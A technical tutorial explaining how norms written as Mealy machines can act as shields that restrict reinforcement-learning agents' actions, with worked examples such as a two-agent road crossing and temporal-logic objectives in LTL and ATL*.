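# Shielding reinforcement-learning agents with norms written as Mealy machines

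## Norms, reinforcement learning and shields: the background

In the study of multi-agent systems, where several programs, robots or people act in one environment, a norm is a rule about what the agents may do. Traffic laws and pandemic hygiene rules are examples. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. A designer can write a norm as a Mealy machine, a simple automaton with a memory, and place it between a learning agent and its environment so that the agent can choose only actions the norm allows. Reinforcement-learning researchers call a component that restricts an agent's actions in this way a shield.

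### A crossing with two agents

*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) gives a small example that illustrates most of what follows. Two roads cross. Agent 1 travels between north and south, and agent 2 between east and west. At every step, both agents simultaneously choose "go" or "noop" (do nothing). An agent that does nothing stays where it is. An agent that goes reaches the other side if the other agent does nothing. If both go, they crash. Agent 1 starts in the north and agent 2 in the east.

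Neither agent can guarantee a safe crossing on its own, because whenever one goes, the other may go too. A norm therefore has to ban "go" for the right agent at the right moment. It cannot ban crashing directly, because neither agent has a "crash" action.

### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning agent deals with its environment in discrete steps. At each step it observes the current state, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward, together with the next state. A policy is a function that assigns an action to each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

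R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The agent does not know the probabilities or the rewards in advance.

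Many learning methods keep an estimate of the Q-value of every state-action pair. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In Q-learning, the best-known of these methods, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

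Suppose agent 1 is the learner. It earns 1 for each crossing, loses 10 in a crash and gets nothing for waiting, while agent 2 goes with probability 0.5. Going then gives agent 1 an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, and waiting gives it 0. These are the Q-values of "go" and "noop", so the best policy is never to move.

At the start the agent knows none of this, so to estimate the Q-value of "go" it has to go often enough for the average to settle. Trying actions to learn their value is called exploration, and taking the action that looks best so far is called exploitation. A common method mixes the two. With a small probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest Q-value. With ε = 0.1, agent 1 would still choose "go" on one step in twenty after it had learnt to wait, and would crash on one step in forty.

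In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give exploration as one reason why reinforcement learning lacks safety guarantees. They add that switching exploration off after training is not enough, since an agent acting on its best current knowledge may still choose an unsafe action. A penalty for crashing steers agent 1 away from "go", but the agent learns about the penalty by crashing.

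### Making a norm effective

Designers can implement a norm by regimentation or enforcement, as Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues (2022) call them in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*. Take the rule that nobody may travel by metro without a valid ticket. A barrier that stays shut until the passenger presents a ticket regiments the rule, because nobody can break it without jumping the barrier. An inspector who fines passengers without tickets enforces it. Passengers can still break the rule under enforcement, and some may decide that the occasional fine is cheaper than the fare. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, make the same distinction between hard and soft constraints, and sketch a soft version in which the norm attaches a cost to an action instead of removing it.

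In these terms, the 10-point penalty for a crash is enforcement, and the learner incurs it many times before changing its behaviour. Regimentation would remove agent 1's "go" action at the crossing whenever going is dangerous. Alechina and colleagues synthesise regimented norms, although they note that their approach could also produce norms with sanctions.

### Mealy machines

Regimenting a norm at the crossing requires working out at every step which actions to remove, and a Mealy machine can do this. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (Perelli, 2019) defines a Mealy machine by six components: a finite set Q of internal states, an initial state q⁰, a set I of inputs, a set O of outputs, a transition function δ and an output function τ. When the machine is in state q and receives input i, it outputs τ(q, i) and moves to state δ(q, i). The machine is deterministic, so the sequence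 of inputs determines the sequence of outputs.

A norm's inputs are states of the world, and its outputs are banned sets, which are sets of action-agent pairs. The norm for the crossing in *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* works as a traffic light. It has two states, q₁ and q₂, and switches between them at every step, whatever the input. In q₁ it bans "go" for agent 2, and in q₂ it bans "go" for agent 1. The table shows the first four steps of a run in which agent 1 goes whenever it can and agent 2 never moves.

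| Step | Positions | Norm state | Banned | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | north, east | q₁ | go for agent 2 | go | noop |
| 1 | south, east | q₂ | go for agent 1 | noop | noop |
| 2 | south, east | q₁ | go for agent 2 | go | noop |
| 3 | north, east | q₂ | go for agent 1 | noop | noop |

The norm bans different actions at steps 1 and 2, although the world state is the same. It is therefore a dynamic norm, which can depend on history, whereas a static norm always bans the same actions in the same world state. Only a dynamic norm can ensure that each agent is able to cross safely whatever the other does. At the start, agent 1 can go safely only if the norm bans "go" for agent 2, and vice versa, so at most one of them can cross safely. If that agent always stays put, the world state never changes, so a static norm never lifts its ban and the other agent waits forever. The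 traffic light avoids this by passing the turn on even if nobody uses it.

The light also changes the best policy. With the same rewards as before and γ = 0.9, if agent 1 can see the norm state, it can go without risk whenever the norm is in q₁ and earn 1 on every second step. Its return is then 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, whereas its best policy without a norm was to stand still and earn nothing.

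### Formulas about runs

Designers state what a norm or a shield must achieve in a temporal logic. The most common one is linear temporal logic, LTL, which describes single runs of a system. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- "Next", written X φ, is true at a step if φ is true at the step after it.
- "Always", written G φ, is true if φ is true now and at every later step.
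- "Eventually", written F φ, is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- "Until", written φ U ψ, is true if ψ is true now or at some later step and φ is true at every step before that.

If the run in the table continues this way, it satisfies G ¬crash, because no crash ever happens. It also satisfies G F south, because agent 1 always visits the south again later, and "north U south". It does not satisfy G(north → X south), which requires agent 1 to be in the south one step after every step it spends in the north. This formula fails at step 3, when the norm bans "go" for agent 1, and the agent is still in the north at step 4.

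G ¬crash is a safety property because any run that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. G F south is not a safety property, because agent 1 may still return to the south however long it has stayed away. LTL cannot express that agent 1 is able to cross no matter what agent 2 does, which requires a logic of strategies such as ATL*.

### Shields

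A shield restricts a learning agent to allowed actions during and after training. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a safety property and a coarse model of the environment. Before each decision, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from; alternatively, it corrects the agent's choice afterwards. An action is safe only if the agent can still avoid every later violation. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must rule out full speed before anything has gone wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues want the shield to interfere as little as possible, and the agent may follow any safe policy.

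A regimented norm restricts an agent's actions as a shield does, but it outputs the banned actions rather than the allowed ones. An agent's allowed set is the actions it is able to do in the current world state, minus those the norm bans for it there. At the first step on the crossing, agent 1 can choose "go" or "noop", and agent 2 can choose only "noop". Both a shield and a norm must leave the agent at least one action. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* ensures this by never banning "noop", while Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield exists where there is no safe action.

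Alechina and colleagues make no assumptions about agents' goals, preferences or internal states, because they have in mind open systems whose agents come from different developers. If a theorem establishes that no run under a norm contains a crash, it therefore also covers a learner that has just started training and chooses more or less at random, provided that the model of the world is right and the agent can pick only allowed actions. Shields also depend on a correct model, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield will not keep the agent out of a harmful state that the model marks as harmless. A theorem of this kind does not establish how quickly an agent learns under a norm or how good its final policy is.

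However, a norm can still be a bad shield. A Mealy machine that always bans "go" for both agents is a well-formed norm and prevents every crash, but it also stops the agents from ever crossing.

### Two lines of work

Research on norms of this kind goes back to Shoham and Tennenholtz's *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They considered buildings with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and if the robots had to negotiate every encounter, they might have more negotiations than they could handle. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, such as keeping to the right of the path, that every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. Formally, a law is a set of pairs, each made up of an action and a condition under which the law forbids it.

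Shoham and Tennenholtz saw that such a law can be too strict as well as too loose. On a square grid with n rows and n columns, their first traffic law sends all the robots round one long snaking loop. This prevents every collision, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach an adjacent square. A second law, for robots that can sense their close neighbours, adds a coarser grid of one-way lanes with priority rules at the junctions. A trip that would take a robot n steps on an empty floor then takes at most about three times as long, provided there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find such laws. They called a law useful if it lets every agent get from any one of a chosen set of states to any other, whatever the other agents do. They proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means that no efficient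 general method is known.

Their conditions refer only to the current state, so these laws are static norms. Huang and colleagues added memory because rules change with circumstances, as a society's norms do between peace and war, and they proved that some objectives cannot be achieved without it. In their example, a producer can serve one customer at a time and two customers keep asking. A static norm can ban serving the first customer, ban serving the second, or ban nothing. Under either ban, one customer is never served, and with no ban the producer may still ignore one of them forever. A norm with memory can track whose turn it is and ensure that both are served. Huang and colleagues' norm is effectively a Mealy machine, though they don't use the term, and it bans combinations of actions by all the agents together. Perelli used the term and applied norms to systems of self-interested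 agents to create stable outcomes or exclude unwanted ones. Alechina and colleagues then gave the norm its present form, with action-agent pairs as output, and took objectives from ATL*.

Shields were first developed, without any learning, to correct reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to outside inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Könighofer and colleagues place it within an older theory, supervisory control, in which a high-level controller disables some of the actions of the controllers below it. They also credit Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with independently developing a related method that relies on a theorem prover.

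The two lines of research have developed largely separately. Alshiekh and colleagues do not mention social laws or norms in their discussion of related work, and the reference list of *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* contains no paper on shields. Yet both lines draw on reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a system that satisfies a temporal-logic formula however its environment behaves. Alshiekh and colleagues use it to build their shields, while the norm papers rely on its result that, for objectives of this type, if any strategy succeeds then one with finite memory does too, so a Mealy machine is enough.

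## Writing a norm as a Mealy machine

Designers can write a small norm by hand. Synthesis algorithms produce norms in the same form, and designers need to be able to read those too.

### The parts of a norm

Alechina and colleagues describe the world by a finite set AP of atomic propositions. These are statements, such as "agent 1 is in the north", that are either true or false at each step. A world state π is the set of propositions that are true at that step. If Ag is the set of agents and Ac the set of actions, a norm is the tuple

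N = ⟨Nrm, q₀, 2^AP, 2^(Ac×Ag), η, illegal⟩

- Nrm is the finite set of norm states, and q₀ is the initial one.
- 2^AP is the set of possible inputs. It contains every subset of AP, and so every world state.
- 2^(Ac×Ag) is the set of possible outputs, the banned sets. A banned set contains pairs (a, j) of an action and an agent.
- The update function η gives the next norm state, η(q, π).
- The function illegal gives the banned set for the current step, illegal(q, π).

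The simplest norm has one norm state and an empty banned set for every input, so it restricts nobody. The tuple doesn't describe what the actions do, so a norm can be applied to any system with the same agents, actions and propositions, including systems in which it is useless.

What an agent may do also depends on what it can do. The capability function Cap(j, π) gives the actions that agent j is able to perform in world state π. If k norms are in force and norm i is in state qᵢ, the agent's allowed set is

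Avl(j) = Cap(j, π) \ ⋃ᵢ {a : (a, j) ∈ illegalᵢ(qᵢ, π)}

The symbol ⋃ collects the bans of all k norms, and the backslash removes them from the agent's capability. Each agent picks one action from its allowed set. The chosen actions together determine the next world state, and each norm moves to ηᵢ(qᵢ, π). Here π is the world state before this transition, so a norm's state always lags one step behind the world's.

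### Five steps

Suppose an agent may make at most three support requests a day. Alechina and colleagues give rules like this as one reason for adding memory to norms. A designer can turn the rule into a machine in five steps.

1. Choose the propositions. This machine needs "requested", which is true if the agent made a request at the previous step, and "midnight", which is true at the first step of each day.
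2. Decide what history matters. Here it is the number of requests since midnight. Their exact times are irrelevant.
3. Give each distinct history a norm state. There are four, for zero, one, two and three requests.
4. Fill in the bans. The machine bans further requests once the count reaches three, including at the step when "requested" raises it from two to three.
5. Check every input in every norm state. Two propositions make four inputs, so there are 16 cases. In some of them "requested" and "midnight" are both true, and the designer has to decide which day the request belongs to.

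In the third step, two histories can share a norm state if the norm should ban the same actions after both, now and whatever happens next. A small change in the rule can therefore make the machine much larger. If the limit is three requests in any 24-hour period, the machine must record when the agent made each recent request, so four norm states are no longer enough.

### Three machines

The first machine forbids agent j to perform action a after proposition p has been true at two steps. Alechina and colleagues give it the norm states q₀, q₁ and q₂, which count those steps. In q₀ and q₁ it bans nothing and moves to the next state whenever p is true. In q₂ it bans (a, j), and it never leaves that state. If p is "the door is open", a door that stays open for two steps raises the count by two. To count separate openings, the machine needs four norm states: no opening yet, one opening with the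 door still open, one opening with the door shut again, and two openings.

Many rules apply from one event until another. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, write such a rule as a conditional prohibition, which has a condition that brings it into force and a deadline that ends it. The second machine is of this type and stops agent j from moving between the start and the end of some procedure. It has two norm states, q₁ while the prohibition is off and q₂ while it is on. Alechina and colleagues define the move from q₁ to q₂ but leave out the way back, without which the agent could never move again. A complete version looks like this:

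| Norm state | World state | Banned | Next norm state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | "start" true, "end" false | move for j | q₂ |
| q₁ | any other | nothing | q₁ |
| q₂ | "end" false | move for j | q₂ |
| q₂ | "end" true | nothing | q₁ |

The ban applies from the step when "start" is true up to, but not including, the step when "end" is true. If both are true at once, it does not begin. This follows the definition of a violation in Alechina, Dastani and Logan, but their prohibitions concern states, such as driving too fast on a certain stretch of road. To regiment such a prohibition, a designer has to work out which actions lead to the forbidden states and ban those actions.

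A conditional prohibition needs only one bit of memory, which limits what it can express. Making every step of a run happen twice in a row doesn't change which conditional prohibitions the run violates, but the first machine would count twice as many occurrences of p, so no conditional prohibition can replace it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan use the same doubling of steps to prove that conditional norms are less expressive than temporal logic about the past.

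The third machine is the traffic light at the crossing. For every world state π, η(q₁, π) = q₂ and η(q₂, π) = q₁, while illegal(q₁, π) = {(go, 2)} and illegal(q₂, π) = {(go, 1)}. The machine ignores its input, so the designer has no propositions to choose and only two cases to check. This time both agents go whenever they can:

| Step | Positions | Norm state | Allowed set of agent 1 | Allowed set of agent 2 |
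|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | north, east | q₁ | {go, noop} | {noop} |
| 1 | south, east | q₂ | {noop} | {go, noop} |
| 2 | south, west | q₁ | {go, noop} | {noop} |
| 3 | north, west | q₂ | {noop} | {go, noop} |

At step 4 both agents are back where they began. Each world state in this run occurs with only one norm state, so a static norm could produce the same run. The two norms differ only when an agent passes up its turn, so a designer who tested the static norm only with agents that always take their turn would not notice that it can keep an agent waiting forever.

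### Why some norms need memory

The static norm fails at the crossing because an agent may sit still. A static norm also fails in Huang and colleagues' example of a producer that serves two customers one at a time, even though the producer never stops working. They require a norm to leave at least one joint action available, so when both customers have ordered, a static norm can only ban serving one of them or ban nothing.

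Huang and colleagues set two objectives. The weaker is that an outstanding order can always still be filled eventually, and the stronger is that every order is filled eventually, whatever the producer chooses. Banning service to either customer fails even the weaker objective, while banning nothing achieves only the weaker one. They conclude that in some systems no static norm achieves both objectives, and state that two dynamic norms each achieve both in systems of this kind. These theorems cover every run that a norm permits and involve no learning.

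One of the dynamic norms is a rota. Each producer has a counter that tracks which customer's turn it is, and the norm bans every action that leaves that customer out. The designer has to decide what happens when that customer has ordered nothing, or the norm may ban every useful action. The other dynamic norm replaces the counter with a queue of the customers who have ordered, which takes more memory. With three customers, a counter has three values, while a queue that holds each customer at most once has 16 possible contents.

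Whether a norm needs memory depends on what the world state records. If the colour of a physical traffic light at the crossing is one of the propositions, "do not go on red" is a static norm and needs no memory. Alechina and colleagues prefer dynamic norms because the environment does not usually record its whole history.

Shields can need memory for a different reason. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which the agent must keep the probability of reaching a bad state at or below 0.1. In one state, the shield can safely allow a certain action only if the agent took another particular action earlier. The classical shields that the paper compares with this case have no memory.

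### Combining norms

Designers can add norms to a system one at a time. Each norm keeps its own state, and an agent may take only the actions that every norm allows. Adding a norm can therefore shrink the agent's set of allowed actions but never enlarge it.

When norms are combined, their numbers of states multiply. The three machines above have three, two and two norm states, which makes 12 combinations. Ten two-state norms have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Storing 20 separate norm states at run time is easy, but the number of combinations matters for algorithms that treat each one as a separate state, and for a learner that has to learn a separate value for each. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* notes that an equivalent system without norms is exponentially large in the number of norms.

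The product is an upper limit, since some combinations may never occur. With two producers and three customers, Huang and colleagues' rota has 3 × 3 = 9 norm states. It starts with producer 1 serving customer 1 and producer 2 serving customer 2, written (1, 2). Both counters then advance together to (2, 3), then (3, 1), then back to (1, 2), so the norm never reaches the other six states.

Norms that work well separately can fail when combined. Suppose the crossing has two traffic lights, one starting in q₁ and the other in q₂. Either light alone lets both agents cross, but together they ban "go" for both agents at every step, so neither agent ever moves. Alechina and colleagues mention a milder conflict, in which a 20 mph speed limit for everyone also prevents ambulances from driving faster.

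### An action that no norm can ban

Norms may leave an agent with no action it can take. Huang and colleagues require that some joint action remain, but they apply this requirement to each norm separately, so it does not prevent the problem. A norm against serving the first customer and a norm against serving the second each meet the requirement, but together they leave the producer without an action, and the run cannot continue. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* includes a "noop" action that no norm can ban, which solves the problem however many norms a designer combines. Adding noop does not affect the 2022 results of Alechina and colleagues.

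Doing nothing is safe at the crossing, where a crash happens only if both agents go, but not in a moving car, which keeps its speed if nobody acts. Standing still can also do harm. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports a crackdown by the US road-safety regulator on driverless cars that get in the way of emergency services.

A norm can require an agent to act only if it can ban "noop", the action of doing nothing. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from Alshiekh and colleagues in which a hot-water tank must never run dry. The tank loses up to one litre a second, and the agent refills it by opening a valve. If the valve is shut and the agent does nothing for long enough, the tank may empty, so the norm must be able to ban "noop" when the level is low.

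In such systems the designer needs to reserve a different action. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no admissible action first tries a braking manoeuvre that its designers have verified in advance for all the robot's operating conditions. If that fails, it backs up to the last state in which it had an admissible action, then searches again with more candidate actions, and calls a human operator as a last resort. The paper also requires developers to report how often the robot uses each fallback, since a robot that stops all the time is safe but useless. A norm can reserve a braking manoeuvre in the same way, but if the manoeuvre takes several steps, the norm must allow every action in it until the manoeuvre is complete.

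### Common mistakes

A ban can easily start one step late, because the norm state changes only at the next step. An example in Alechina and colleagues has this fault. Agent 2 can ask or wait. If it asks, the proposition "work" is true at the next step; otherwise "rest" is. The objective requires two steps of rest after every step of work. The norm starts in q₀, where it bans nothing, and moves to q₁ when "work" is true. In q₁ and a third state, q₂, it bans "ask" for agent 2. But at the first step of work the norm is still in q₀, so agent 2 can ask again, and the next step is then work instead of rest.

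To correct this, the designer can ban "ask" in q₀ whenever "work" is true. The norm then needs only one other state, q₁, which bans "ask" for one more step before the norm returns to q₀. The table shows both versions when agent 2 asks whenever it can.

| Step | World with the late ban | Can agent 2 ask? | World with the corrected ban | Can agent 2 ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | neither | yes | neither | yes |
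| 1 | work | yes | work | no |
| 2 | work | no | rest | no |
| 3 | rest | no | rest | yes |
| 4 | rest | no | work | no |
| 5 | rest | yes | rest | no |

In a log, the fault appears as a forbidden action that gets through once after the trigger and is then blocked. The first of the three machines above has the same delay, since agent j can still perform a at the step when p is true for the second time. Huang and colleagues avoid the delay by updating the norm state with the world state the system is entering. But their norms always start in the same norm state, so a trigger that is already true at the first step does not change the norm state.

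Another mistake is to use a proposition whose truth the sensors cannot determine. Alechina, Dastani and Logan consider a speed limit of 60 mph on part of a ring road, with a camera that can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70 mph. The camera cannot distinguish a car at 60 from one at 70, so a monitor that relies on it returns "undefined" for both. Their algorithm replaces the norm with one that the monitor can check and that misses as few violations as possible, which in this case amounts to a limit of 70 mph.

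A shield cannot return "undefined", because at every step it must either ban an action or leave it available. The designer must therefore choose between letting some cars speed and slowing down some that obey the limit. A norm can also get stuck in a state if a signal is missing. If the sensor for "end" fails in the second machine, the norm stays in q₂ and agent j never moves again. Varricchione and colleagues let the norm and the learner use different features of the world, so a designer can improve the norm's sensors without giving them to the learner.

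Designers also write rules about actions for machines whose only input is the world state. In the hot-water tank, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear. The water level does not reliably show what the agent did. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second while the tank loses up to one, so the level may stay the same whether the valve is open or shut. A norm based only on the level will sometimes ban a permitted change or allow a forbidden one.

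One remedy is to add the valve's position to the propositions, as Varricchione and colleagues do. They write a condition on the past for each action. The agent may open a shut valve only if the valve was also shut at the previous two steps and the tank holds at most 93 litres. The limit is 93 litres because an open valve can raise the level by six litres in three seconds, and the level has to stay below 100. As a Mealy machine, the three-second rule needs four norm states, which record whether the valve was last open or shut and whether it had been so for one step or longer. The current input gives the valve's position at the third step.

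The other remedy is to let the machine read actions. In Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, the next internal state depends on the action the agent has just chosen. The list of safe actions cannot depend on that action, because the agent chooses only after receiving the list. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) goes further and starts from a finite automaton that specifies unsafe sequences of actions. A supervisor then disables actions in each state so that the agent cannot complete such a sequence.

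A machine that reads actions is no longer a norm as Alechina and colleagues define it, so their theorems do not apply to it directly. To use the theorems, a designer can instead record each agent's last action in the world state, which requires at most one extra proposition for each action-agent pair.

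## Stating what the norm must guarantee

An objective describes how the system should behave, and a norm is the set of bans that brings this about. At the crossing, the objective is about crashes and positions, but the norm can only ban "go". A norm meets an objective if the objective's formula is true of the system once the norm is in force.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, observe that norms are especially hard to design when the language of the objective has no direct link to the language of the norms. They start from recorded runs, each labelled with whether it satisfies the objective, and look for a norm that fits the labels. These labels cover only the recorded runs, whereas a formula covers every run that the model allows, including the unusual ones that an exploring learner produces.

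### The strategy quantifier

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL* for systems whose parts make their own choices. ATL* adds a strategy quantifier, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, to the operators of LTL. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in group A have strategies that make ψ true whatever the other agents do. A strategy picks an agent's next action from the history so far, and under a norm it can pick only allowed actions.

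Alur and colleagues explain the quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ as a game between a protagonist and an antagonist. At each step the protagonist chooses an action for every agent in A, and then the antagonist chooses for all the other agents. The game never ends, so their choices produce an infinite run. The protagonist wins if the run satisfies ψ, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true if the protagonist has a strategy that wins against every antagonist.

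If A is empty, the antagonist controls every agent, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means that every run satisfies ψ. If A is the set Ag of all agents, the protagonist controls every agent, so ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩ψ means that at least one run satisfies ψ. At the crossing without a norm, both agents together can keep crossing safely by taking turns, but agent 1 cannot ensure this alone. Alur and colleagues call what the agents can achieve together a collaborative possibility, and what one agent can ensure against the other an adversarial one.

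### Permissions and prohibitions

Alechina and colleagues single out two classes of objective. A strategic permission gives a group the ability to achieve something. It has the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, where φ contains no further strategy quantifiers, or joins several such formulas with "and" and "or". In their example, ambulances should be able to park in their designated places at a hospital. For each ambulance i, the objective is

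⟨⟨i⟩⟩G(readyᵢ → X parkᵢ)

Under the norm, ambulance i must be able to ensure that whenever it is ready to park, it is in its place at the next step. A norm can achieve this by banning all other agents from parking there. Leaving the ambulance's own actions unrestricted is not enough for a strategic permission, because other agents may be in the way.

A strategic prohibition denies a group an ability and has the form ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, or combines such formulas in the same way. Alechina and colleagues take a set D of juvenile delinquents who should not be able to organise a road race:

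¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩F road_race

Banning everyone from driving fast would achieve this, but ambulances may need permission to drive fast. A norm that bans fast driving only for the members of D satisfies both objectives.

However, ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩F road_race means only that D cannot guarantee a race regardless of what everyone else does. Suppose a resident can always stop a race by parking across the street. The prohibition is then true even with no norm in force, yet D can still race on any night when no resident blocks the street. If the city later bans parking across the street, D gains the ability to force a race, and the prohibition becomes false even though nobody has lifted a ban.

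A prohibition also does not mean that the other agents can prevent the outcome. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) notes that if a group has no strategy to ensure φ, the remaining agents may still have no strategy to ensure ¬φ. For example, at the crossing without a norm, agent 1 cannot ensure that exactly one agent moves at the first step, because agent 2 may copy whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2 cannot prevent this outcome either, because agent 1 may do the opposite of what agent 2 does.

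### Strategy contexts

In ATL*, each strategy quantifier discards the strategies chosen before it. Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, call this quantification "forgetful". Suppose a designer wants to express that agent 1 can act in such a way that agent 2 has a free choice between crossing safely and staying put:

⟨⟨1⟩⟩(⟨⟨2⟩⟩X(west ∧ ¬crash) ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X east)

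Without a norm, agent 1 can do this by waiting. But the formula is false because ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ releases agent 1 from its strategy, so agent 1 may then go and cause a crash.

ATL* with strategy contexts (ATL*sc) keeps the chosen strategies in a context. Its quantifier ⟨·A·⟩ adds strategies for the agents in A to the context, and the agents follow them until the formula replaces or removes them. The formula above is true with ⟨·1·⟩ and ⟨·2·⟩ in place of ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩.

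Laroussinie and Markey give the example of a server S that controls a shared resource. For two clients, their formula is

⟨·S·⟩G(¬(access₁ ∧ access₂) ∧ ⟨·1·⟩F access₁ ∧ ⟨·2·⟩F access₂)

The server has a policy under which the clients never use the resource together and each client can always gain access, whatever the other does. In ATL*, whose quantifiers are forgetful, evaluating a client's abilities would release the server from its policy, so the server could refuse every request. A norm, like the server's policy, stays fixed while the agents choose how to act.

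ATL*sc can also express that a Nash equilibrium exists, which ATL* cannot, as *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) points out. If each agent j has a goal ψⱼ, the formula is

⟨·Ag·⟩ ⋀ⱼ (¬ψⱼ → ¬⟨·j·⟩ψⱼ)

The symbol ⋀ⱼ joins the conditions for all agents with "and". The formula is true if there is a strategy for each agent such that no agent who misses its goal could reach it by changing only its own strategy. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* gives this formula as an example objective. But the paper's definition of ⟨·A·⟩ adds strategies only for agents that have none in the context, so agent j could never change its strategy and the formula would be true of every system. The formula has its intended meaning under Laroussinie and Markey's definition, in which the new strategy replaces the old one.

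A Nash equilibrium can also be unsafe. Suppose each agent at the crossing aims to be safely across at the next step, and both go. They crash and miss their goals, but this is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that had waited instead would also have missed its goal. Laroussinie and Markey note that a designer can add requirements to the equilibrium, such as G ¬crash. The formula then means that a safe equilibrium exists, but learning agents may still not find it.

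### An ability is not a guarantee

The same gap between existence and behaviour decides whether a norm can serve as a shield. *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* sets this objective for the crossing:

⟨·1·⟩(G ¬crash ∧ G(north → F south) ∧ G(south → F north))

Agent 1 must have a strategy that avoids every crash and keeps it crossing forever. The traffic light meets this objective. So does a norm with only half of the traffic light's restrictions, which bans "go" for agent 2 in q₁ and bans nothing in q₂, because agent 1 can go in q₁ and wait in q₂.

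If both agents are learners at the start of training and choose at random between "go" and "noop" whenever the norm allows both, they both go with probability 0.25 on each step in q₂. The first ten steps include five such steps, so the probability of a crash within ten steps is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent. The safe strategy exists throughout, but agent 1 hasn't learned it yet, and may depart from it to explore even after learning it.

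A designer who wants a shield should require that no joint behaviour leads to a crash:

¬⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩F crash

This is equivalent to ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬crash, which means that no run contains a crash. Half a traffic light fails this test because both agents can go at step 1. The full light passes, since a crash requires both agents to go and one of them can only wait. The formula covers every run, so the result holds for any learning method.

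The half light becomes the full traffic light if it also bans "go" in q₂, the action that agent 1's safe strategy avoids. The extra ban doesn't affect an agent that already follows the strategy, but it protects one that is still learning.

The norm must guarantee that no crash happens, which is stronger than guaranteeing that no single agent can force one. At the crossing without a norm, neither agent can force a crash, because the other may wait, but they crash if both go. Alur and colleagues state the general rule that if a condition always holds in a system, then no component can violate it alone, but the converse is false. The table compares five norms.

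| Norm | Neither agent can force a crash alone | Agent 1 can keep crossing safely | Agent 2 can keep crossing safely | No joint behaviour leads to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | yes | no | no | no |
| Half a traffic light | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Go" always banned for agent 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Go" always banned for both | yes | no | no | yes |
| Full traffic light | yes | yes | yes | yes |

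An ability can be enough if the designer controls the agents that have it. If agent 1 is a fixed program that follows the safe strategy, half a traffic light prevents every crash no matter how agent 2 explores, because ⟨·1·⟩ covers everything agent 2 might do. For a requirement that must never fail, the group in the quantifier should therefore contain only agents whose strategies the designer can fix, which means it should be empty if all the agents are learners.

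### Keeping the task possible

If the objective contains only a prohibition, a norm that always bans "go" for both agents satisfies it. The objective must therefore also include permissions that keep the task possible.

A collaborative permission may be too weak. The static version of the traffic light can keep an agent waiting forever, yet it satisfies ⟨⟨Ag⟩⟩(G F south ∧ G F west) because the agents can keep crossing if both take every turn. Since a learner may well sit still, each agent needs its own permission, such as ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G F west.

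Even that permission applies only from the start of the run. Suppose a norm gives agent 1 regular turns but bans it from moving for ever once it misses one. At the start, agent 1 can keep crossing by taking every turn, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G F south is true. An exploring learner will soon miss a turn and lose the ability. To rule out such norms, the designer can require the ability at every step of every run:

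⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨1⟩⟩F north ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F south)

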